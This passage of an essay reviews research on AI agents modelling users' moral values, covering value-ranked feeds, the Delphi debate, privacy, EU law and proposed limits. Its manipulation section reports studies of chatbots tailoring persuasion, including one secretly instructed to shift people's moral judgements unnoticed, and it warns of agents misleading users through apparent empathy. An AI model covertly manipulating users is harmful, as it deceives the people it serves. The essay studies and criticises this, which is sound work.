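The two approaches can also be combined. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters are named after values but learn from preferences, and the Swiss train study estimated the weights on named values from travellers' choices.

### Ranking a feed by values

Social media offers a test in which people see the result and can correct it. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had GPT-4o score posts from 0 to 6 on each of the nineteen values. Users give each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The program then ranks the posts by their weighted totals. Suppose Grace sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and reputation to −1:

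| Post | Caring | Achievement | Reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collects coats for a shelter | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A friend passes her nursing exams | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| An influencer lists his awards | 0 | 6 | 5 | −2 |

In the first experiment, 141 Americans compared two versions of their own X feed, one in the platform's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly on a questionnaire. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 89.7% for feeds ranked by caring, but only 47.1% for feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

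In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and recognised the resulting feed 63.4% of the time. The rate was 72.6% for those who had changed one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed more. With several weights, each value has less influence on the feed's order, and people have more to keep in mind.

People may recognise a feed without preferring it, and these experiments didn't measure whether they would keep using one. But the value-ranked feeds differed greatly from the platform's own, which gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty. Among people who could move all the sliders, the order of the value-ranked feed was almost unrelated to the platform's (a rank correlation of 0.06).

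Errors matter less in this use than in personal advice, because a mislabelled post is only one of twenty on the screen, and Grace can move a slider and see what changes. She should set the sliders herself, since someone who values achievement highly may still not want to read about other people's promotions. People's settings correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.39 on average, so an agent that set the sliders from a questionnaire would often get them wrong.

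## Should AI agents model the values of the people they deal with?

People can use the same words to ask for different things, so an agent needs some idea of what matters to the person it is helping. That is a good reason to model that person's values, so that it can understand them and, within limits, adapt to them, but it is not a good reason for the agent to treat those values as correct or adopt them as its own.

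### The case for modelling

Suppose Ines and Marek, who work at different firms, give their AI agents the same instruction: "Write to my manager and explain why the order went out late. Keep it short." Each agent can see from the emails that a colleague forgot to book the courier. Ines cares most about fairness and wants the message to state plainly who forgot what. Marek cares most about loyalty and wants it to say that the team missed the booking and has fixed the problem. Both messages are true, but Ines and Marek would each be annoyed if their agent sent the other's version.

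Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that more detailed instructions would not fully solve this. They start from Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Socrates asks whether you should return a borrowed knife to a friend who is enraged and wants to kill someone. You could add an exception for angry friends, but you would then have to decide how angry is too angry. People settle such cases using values that are not in the rule. Badea and Artus add that strange interpretations become more dangerous as a machine gains more power to act. An agent that sends emails can do much more harm with one than a chess program can.

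This argument shows that an agent needs values to interpret instructions, but not that it needs a profile of each user. A loyalty score of 0.7 also needs interpreting, and an agent could take it as a reason to cover up a safety fault. Badea and Artus would rather teach machines by example, hoping the machines will develop something like a virtuous character.

The argument for modelling individuals is that people differ. An agent that knows nothing about Marek still has to choose a message, and its choice will depend on what its makers trained it to favour. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets for testing models' moral judgement in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026). They traced most of these to three earlier datasets, built mainly from Reddit posts and crowdworkers' answers, and they warn that Reddit overrepresents young North American men. Kirgis found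 that models judge disloyalty more leniently than Americans do, so a default assistant might well write Ines's message for Marek.

By contrast, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, want one universal framework for AI ethics. They point out that governments and other bodies have issued more than 80 sets of guidance, many of them vague or conflicting. A universal framework could forbid lying in both messages, but it could hardly determine which of two honest messages Marek would prefer.

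A model of someone's values can also help an agent understand ordinary words. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that people with different backgrounds can cooperate because they understand each other's values. Ines writes "keep it short" to mean "no excuses", while Marek writes it to mean "no names". An agent that misread Marek might cut the apology from his message but keep the name. If he then complained that the message was "too much", the agent might shorten it again and still leave the name in.

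### Delphi and the difference between describing and judging

The best-known objection to machine models of morality is that what people value doesn't settle what is right. It came to public attention in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system that gave moral verdicts on situations users typed in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi was trained on 1.7 million examples based on crowdworkers' judgements of everyday situations. Delphi answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear and "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child. On new examples from the same collection, Jiang and colleagues counted 92.8% of its answers as correct, compared with 60.2% for the language model GPT-3 (2020).

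Delphi also approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist and sexist verdicts from Delphi, and that its website added a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not solve the problem. A moral judgement ranks some actions above others, so a system that outputs "it's wrong" is telling people how to behave, whatever its makers intend. Its judgements reflect the average view of the people in its training data. Averaging works well for a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight because anyone can check the true weight, but moral questions have no such check, and the majority can be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies also change their moral views through debate,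 as they did over slavery, but nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it responsible for its answers, a situation Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

An earlier version of the critique appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They say Delphi only describes what people think, much as the World Values Survey has reported moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. "People think abandoning babies is bad" is a claim about people, whereas "abandoning babies is bad" is a moral claim. They also reject the criticism that a model built from conflicting judgements must contradict itself, arguing that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They agree that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice.

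Talat and colleagues have the better argument about Delphi's answers. Unlike a survey, the answers didn't show who took part or how their opinions divided. Jiang and colleagues also included training data meant to counter racism and sexism, which was sensible but meant that the answers didn't simply describe people's opinions. Jiang and colleagues are right that conflicting judgements can be a starting point for consistent principles, though they concede that Delphi doesn't resolve the conflicts as philosophical theories of that process require.

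Delphi also described the moral views of a narrow group. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) put standard morality questionnaires to Delphi and found that its answers tended to match the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the 21st-century United States. For instance, it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find this offensive.

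In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology. They criticise about ten works, including Delphi, for being presented as descriptive or applied ethics while producing models that pass judgement on new situations.

A personal value profile avoids part of this problem because it specifies whose values it describes. But Marek putting loyalty first doesn't show that loyalty should come first. The agent leaves out the colleague's name because the message is Marek's, and he is entitled to decide how to word it. That reason holds even if his priorities are mistaken, but it is much weaker when the decision seriously affects someone else.

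### Mistaken, adaptive and changing values

People can be wrong about what matters to them, or settle for too little. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people with few options often form adaptive preferences, meaning they learn to want only what they can get. A woman whose employer has passed her over for promotion for twenty years may say she isn't ambitious and may have stopped applying for better jobs. An agent that relied on what she says or does might never show her a vacancy she would love.

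People sometimes discover what they value only when they are about to lose it. Badea and Artus give an example from American football, in which players once linked arms in a "flying wedge" and charged down the field. This broke no rules, but it made the game dangerous and dull, and the sport eventually banned it. Badea and Artus suggest people may not have realised how much they valued skill and creativity in the game until the wedge threatened both. A profile of their values drawn up beforehand could easily have missed these.

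People's judgements may also depend on how they encounter a problem. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

It is reasonable for an agent to keep its model of a person's values up to date, and McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents rather than something designers finish once. But they also point out that agents can shape people's values. If an agent's advice gradually makes someone more ambitious, an updated profile will partly reflect the agent's influence.

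Updating doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences either, because new evidence may only confirm that the woman has given up. The agent could instead estimate what she would want if she had had better opportunities, but then it would be replacing her judgement with its own. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lists unjustified paternalism among the ways AI systems can fail the people they are meant to help. A more modest solution is for the agent to use her profile to order her options without hiding any important ones, so that she still sees the vacancy and can decide for herself.

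### Harm to others and confirmed prejudice

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to shortlist tenants, and the agent learns from his past choices that he never picks Roma applicants. If it adapts to this preference, it will discriminate for him more consistently than he might have alone. A system that serves each person's values can therefore do the same damage that Talat and colleagues worry about in a system that repeats a majority's prejudices.

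Designers could respond by setting limits that no profile can override. Jiang and colleagues favour a hybrid of this kind, based on the philosopher John Rawls's view that moral theory should "work from both ends", starting from people's judgements but allowing principles of justice to correct them. They used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test whether Delphi recognised the same rights for everyone. The landlord's agent could similarly take account of how long he wants a tenant to stay, but refuse to consider ethnicity.

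Such limits are a good answer to the objection, but somebody has to set them for everyone, which brings the makers' values back in. Clausen and colleagues note that moral theories conflict, so it is uncertain which principles to impose. The disagreement is therefore about how much the limits should leave to individual users. Marek's choice of wording seems harmless, but if his manager is about to fire the wrong colleague, leaving out the name could mean that person loses their job.

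An agent can also do harm by always agreeing with its user. If the landlord cares most about security and his assistant presents every issue as a question of security, he may never hear a good argument against his views. Talat and colleagues think moral progress depends on that kind of disagreement. The agent could instead use its model of him to explain an opposing view in terms he would take seriously, though this could become manipulation.

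### Reasons that don't fit the categories

Marek may not be especially loyal. Perhaps the colleague covered for him last year, and he is returning the favour. An agent that recorded this as a high loyalty score might protect all his teammates, including one whose mistakes he has been trying to report for months.

Clausen and colleagues report a related criticism that moral foundations theory wrongly counts personality traits such as authoritarianism as morality. Vida and colleagues add that it is a theory of psychology, not ethics, so a person's high authority score isn't evidence that they are right to obey.

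Scores and weights can also distort how values relate to each other. London and Heidari object to representing a person's well-being as a single number, because this implies that they would trade any part of their life for enough of another. The scoring formula from the clinic example has the same problem. Suppose Ines gives honesty a weight of 0.9 and kindness a weight of 0.1:

| Message | Honesty | Kindness | Total |
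|---|---|---|---|
| Completely honest but blunt | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| Slightly misleading but very kind | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The agent would choose the misleading message. If Ines is never willing to mislead anyone, raising the weight on honesty won't fully fix this, because a message with a small enough deception could still score highest. A weight of 1 would prevent that, but the agent would then ignore kindness even when choosing between two honest messages. It would be better to rule out misleading messages first and then choose the kindest of the rest.

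An agent based on a language model doesn't have to use fixed categories. It could keep a note that Marek owes this colleague a favour and doesn't want to blame him. The objection therefore applies more to particular kinds of model than to modelling itself. But notes are harder to test than scores, and most of the evidence on how accurately systems detect values concerns fixed categories.

### Understanding, predicting, adapting and adopting

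An agent that believes Marek is loyal could use this belief in four ways. It could understand him better by reading "keep it short" as a request to leave out names. It could predict whether he would report a colleague for cheating on expenses. It could adapt to him by writing "we missed the booking". Or it could adopt his loyalty as its own value and, for example, leave his colleagues' mistakes out of a record that an auditor will read.

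The objections don't apply equally to all four uses:

| Objection | Understand | Predict | Adapt | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values don't settle what is right | No | No | When others are affected | Yes |
| Values may be mistaken or adaptive | Slightly | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Values may change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serving them may harm others | Slightly | Depends on the purpose | Yes | Yes |
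| Categories may miss the real reasons | Yes | If it makes predictions worse | Yes | Yes |

Understanding people is the easiest use of value modelling to defend, because an agent can understand why a landlord wants a certain kind of tenant and still refuse to help him discriminate. But the agent does have to get his reasons right.

A system can use people's values to predict their behaviour even when those values are mistaken. A woman who has given up on promotion probably won't apply for a more senior job, and a system could predict this without assessing whether she would be happier in it. But general values predict behaviour poorly, and the predictions may benefit an employer or advertiser more than the person they are about.

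Adapting to a user's values faces nearly every objection, but setting firm limits and letting the user correct the agent address much of the criticism. Adopting the user's values is much harder to justify, because the agent would then apply them to decisions the user has no right to make.

An agent may still need values of its own, and Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that it can have them. They say values rank options and motivate choices, so a system that makes choices can embody values in a way that a bridge can't. They cite experiments with text-based games in which agents behaved more ethically when they had an "artificial conscience" or ethical instructions in their prompts. They think such values are important when nobody is supervising the agent. For instance, a trading agent shouldn't place fake orders to move prices.

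This is a good argument for building honesty and fairness into agents, but not for copying the user's values, because a trader who cares mainly about wealth might approve of the fake orders.

Talat and colleagues doubt that machines need a sense of ethics, noting that seat belts protect people without understanding morality. The comparison works for tools that people closely supervise, but not for an agent that has to decide what to leave out of an email. Their concern about accountability is more persuasive, because an agent can't answer for its choices and the people who build and deploy it have to.

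### What agents could rely on instead

One alternative is to start from principles that people with different values can all accept. Iason Gabriel defends this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), arguing that because people disagree about morality, designers should look for fair principles instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. He discusses three ways to find them: looking for agreement between moral traditions, for example on human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's views through voting or similar methods.

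Looking for agreement and voting both require knowing what whole populations value, including where they disagree. Asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position requires less of this knowledge. None of these methods requires a profile of Marek. They would be a good source of limits for the landlord's agent, but those limits would probably permit both Marek's message and Ines's, so the agent would still have to find out which one its user wanted.

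In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that an agent should follow norms suited to its social role, agreed on by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. A good human assistant would help Marek word his message and keep his confidences, but wouldn't deceive his manager. This approach gives the agent standards of its own without making it adopt Marek's. The agent still needs to know something about his values, because an assistant who never learned how he likes to treat his colleagues wouldn't do the job well. Agreeing on the norms also requires knowing what managers and colleagues care about.

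London and Heidari focus on what people are able to do and be. Building on Sen's work, they write a person's "functionings", such as living safely at home or reading the news, as

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* stands for the person's resources, *s* for the conditions of their society, *c* for personal characteristics such as eyesight, and *f* for how they use their resources. A person's freedom is the set of combinations of functionings they could achieve with the resources and uses open to them. For example, a two-storey house gives someone with strong legs a safe place to live, but it may become unsafe as they grow old.

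An AI system that reads aloud can expand what a woman who is losing her sight is able to do. But London and Heidari argue that to really assist her, it must also advance the plans that matter to her. The system may help a great deal if she wants to read her grandchildren's letters, but it may not help at all if she mostly misses meeting people at the library. The agent therefore needs to know her plans, which a benevolence score would not reveal. This approach deals with adaptive preferences better than a value profile does, because it considers what she could do as well as what she has become used to wanting.

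The simplest alternative is to ask. The agent could ask Marek whether the message should mention who forgot the booking, which would resolve his case without any profile and leave the decision to him. As with Hana's resignation letter, the question is worth the interruption because he can't take the message back.

To ask this question, the agent has to know that people care about naming colleagues and disagree about when to do it. It can have this general knowledge of human values without knowing anything about Marek. If it remembers his answers, it will still gradually build a profile of his values, but from what he chose to tell it.

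## What harm can inferred values do, and what limits are proposed?

A profile of someone's values can harm them by exposing what they wanted to keep private, by helping others manipulate them, or by describing them wrongly. Language models can persuade people, but in most large experiments, tailoring a message to its reader made it little more persuasive. Errors in describing people are better documented, though nobody has shown how much more they affect some people than others. EU law protects inferred political and religious beliefs quite strongly, but it is less clear about inferred values.

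### Exposure

Suppose Samira asks a chatbot to plan a wedding menu without pork or alcohol, and later to keep her evenings free during Ramadan. She never states her religion, but the chatbot could easily guess it. Staab and colleagues, cited by Yun and colleagues, found that language models inferred sensitive personal attributes from ordinary text almost as well as people did, at a fraction of the cost. Companies have a reason to use such guesses. OpenAI, for example, has introduced advertisements based on what people discuss with its chatbot.

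A value profile alone is a weak guide to a person's politics. Based on the average correlations outside the United States, a program guessing which half of the political spectrum people belong to would be right about 63% of the time using only their authority scores, and about 55% using only their care scores. Combining several values would improve the guesses, but the messages from which a profile is inferred probably reveal more than the scores do. Deleting the messages and keeping the scores would therefore reduce exposure but not eliminate it.

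Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to such inferences. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States ran their chat histories through a tool that showed personal inferences and the messages behind them. Each participant rated about twelve inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. The participant chose half of these inferences, and the software chose the other half because they seemed sensitive.

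Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was only 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One woman read that she might be socially isolated, and was disturbed because she hadn't expected the system to infer this from her earlier chats.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and what it was about:

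| Who would use it, and why | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Many participants objected when the system drew conclusions from text they had written or pasted for another purpose. It treated details in a job advert as facts about the applicant, and it mistook brainstorming for a course for a lasting interest in acting. They wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could see accurate ones, have some expire, and approve any sharing with other companies.

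These results probably understate how concerned people would be in practice. Half of the participants described themselves as very concerned about privacy, but all of them were willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, and nobody used the inferences against them. The study also had no separate category for values, and participants had mixed reactions to the nearest one, psychological traits.

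### Manipulation

An agent that knows someone's values can present whatever it wants them to do as a way to act on those values. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* suggests that such arguments work because they "feel right", without requiring much thought. Profiling people and writing a separate message for each used to be expensive, but *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that language models may make it affordable. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an agent uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them.

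In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion based on moral values. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short chat with GPT-4o (2024) about transgender rights or to no chat. The model received each person's moral foundations scores and instructions to argue in terms of that person's strongest values. Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale. A week later, the researchers could no longer reliably distinguish the effect from zero.

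This experiment doesn't show what the tailoring contributed, because nobody had an untailored chat. Crabtree and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the model had used both of a person's top two foundations in 36% of chats and neither in 16%. People whose top two were both used warmed by about 4.8 points more than people for whom neither was used, after adjusting for politics, care and fairness scores, and other differences. But the model mostly argued from fairness and care, so a good match often meant that the person already held the values that best suited the argument. The adjustments may not have removed that advantage.

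Results are less alarming in experiments that include an untailored message. In 2024, *Green and Good?* tested climate messages with five moral frames on 715 Americans. Matching the frame to a reader's moral foundations didn't increase support for climate policy, although a mismatched frame made the message seem less effective.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. Messages from GPT-4 (2023) generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and messages tailored to people's demographics and politics did no better than a single generic argument. The University of Oxford (2024) had reported a similar result. Kobi Hackenburg, one of the Oxford researchers, suggested that tailoring text may not be very effective, or that GPT-4 may have been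 bad at it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a small benefit from personalisation. Its models received people's starting opinions and written reasons for them, and some had also trained on demographic and political details. Across its studies, this information added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point. That is compatible with Argyle and colleagues' null result, since their experiments couldn't reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points.

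Other studies report larger benefits. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites work in which messages tailored to personality or values worked better than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to readers' demographics raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies.

The general persuasiveness of language models is better established. In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues report three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarized policies. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient as intended, and the shift was larger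 two weeks later. The participants didn't notice the chatbot's aim. The effects are very large for such a small sample and may shrink in a replication, but they suggest that a hidden aim could be more dangerous than a value profile.

The null results may not apply to personal agents. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that information harder to obtain than demographics might make tailoring more effective, and a profile built from months of private conversation would be such information. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments on AI persuasion require people to read or listen; outside a study, people can stop reading or listening. A good test would randomly assign people to tailored or untailored arguments from an agent they had used for months.

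### Misdescription

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, inaccurate inferences bothered people at least as often as accurate ones. Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable.

Errors can harm some groups much more than others even when the average error is small. For example, a system might predict a tradition score of 3 for every student who doesn't discuss religion or family customs. If nine secular students would rate themselves 2.5 and one devout student would rate herself 5.5, the average error is only 0.7 points, but the error for the devout student is 2.5. Yun and colleagues' system did tend to underrate tradition, and participants complained that it missed cultural nuances.

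An AI system can favour certain values even when it has accurate scores for the user. Crabtree and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's questionnaire results, and it still put most weight on fairness in about nine chats out of ten. People who scored high on loyalty, authority or purity also changed their attitudes less. The topic of the chats may explain part of this, since arguments for transgender rights lend themselves to fairness and care. But an AI adviser that favoured fairness in the same way would serve many religious and traditional users badly.

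The evidence that these errors affect some groups more than others is still indirect. Yun and colleagues had only 20 participants, too few to compare accuracy across religions or cultures. Questionnaires aren't a neutral alternative, because people in different countries interpret some items differently, especially those about purity.

A wrong profile can also reinforce itself. Suppose Yusuf is close to his parents but uses a chatbot mainly for job applications, so the chatbot infers that he cares most about achievement. When he asks whether to take a job abroad, it praises his ambition and recommends going. If he follows the advice, his next conversations will be about his career, and the profile will look even more accurate.

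Yusuf might notice that the advice doesn't fit him. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less money than generic ones, so a poor match can put people off. But flattering advice may be harder to reject, because many people want to think of themselves as ambitious.

### What EU law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers data from which someone could deduce sensitive information. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it.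 A provider that recorded Samira as Muslim would therefore need her explicit consent or another exception, even if she were only cooking for Muslim guests.

The EU's AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. One, with some exceptions, is using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The content of a message isn't biometric data, so this ban doesn't cover inferring Samira's religion from her menu.

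The other ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that posed as a loyal friend to talk someone into a ruinous investment could well meet these conditions, but one that presented a gym membership as a matter of self-discipline probably wouldn't. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it doesn't include strong values among these vulnerabilities.

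Advertising has stricter rules. Online platforms may not target ads by profiling people on sensitive data, including political opinions and religious beliefs. Since October 2025, anyone targeting political ads online has also had to get people's separate, explicit consent and has not been allowed to profile them on such data at all.

These rules leave several cases of inference from text unclear:

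- The GDPR doesn't define "philosophical beliefs", so a high score for tradition may or may not count as one. A score could also count because it hints at someone's politics, but the two rulings don't specify how reliable the hint must be.
- The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves. If someone posts about a nurses' strike, it is debatable whether she has also made public the political views that software infers from her post.
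- The GDPR exempts purely personal activities. If Samira's cousin analysed the family's group chat at home out of curiosity, the law might not apply to him, although it would apply to a company that processed the messages for him.
- A chatbot that argues for a policy in a private conversation may not count as advertising, and the AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if significant harm is at least likely.

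### Which limits have researchers tested?

**Consent** is the most common proposal and the basis of much of the law, but people can't give informed consent to inferences they don't foresee. Monteiro and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their text. They propose showing users each new inference with its evidence, so they can accept or reject it before the system uses it. This is a better form of consent, but they haven't tested it in everyday use, and they warn that constant approval requests could become a burden.

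One person's consent also doesn't cover the people they talk to. The *Value Faces* software of Koo and colleagues rated only the person who uploaded a chat, but its model also processed the messages that person had received. The researchers replaced names with labels and discarded the messages after the analysis, which reduced the risk to people who had not agreed to take part.

**Visible profiles** have had more testing. Both *Value Faces* and Monteiro and colleagues' tool let people trace a conclusion back to specific conversations, and participants in the Monteiro study used this evidence to judge what had gone wrong. Neither study tested whether editing a profile leads to better advice. The closest test of editing is the social media feed with value sliders, where people recognised the effect of their settings somewhat more often than chance.

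**Storage on the user's device** would keep a profile away from advertisers and reduce the damage from a leak at the provider. *Value Faces* reads the exported chat file in the user's browser, but then sends the messages to a model on servers that the university controls. A phone can easily store ten scores, but running a model of that size on it is much harder. Local storage also wouldn't stop an agent on the phone from manipulating or misdescribing the user.

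**Bans on persuasive use** fit what Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted, since they were much less comfortable with advertisers than with the provider. But if tailoring adds only about half a percentage point, banning it would leave most of a chatbot's persuasive power. It would make more sense to ban agents from pushing a product or a policy without telling the user, whether or not they use a profile. I found no experiment that tests such a ban.

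Warning people about targeting is a weaker measure. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that warnings on political ads tailored to readers' personalities didn't eliminate the ads' persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). A dissertation by Jansen found that people who realise an ad is targeting them resist it and think less of its source. Warnings may therefore help people who notice them, but they can't replace restrictions on the sender.

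Any ban would also need a way to detect violations. An auditor could adapt the method of Crabtree and colleagues, who had a second language model score the moral framing of every chat and then compared the scores with the user's profile. The auditor would use test accounts with different values that ask the same questions, and check whether the agent recommends the same product to all of them but gives them different reasons.
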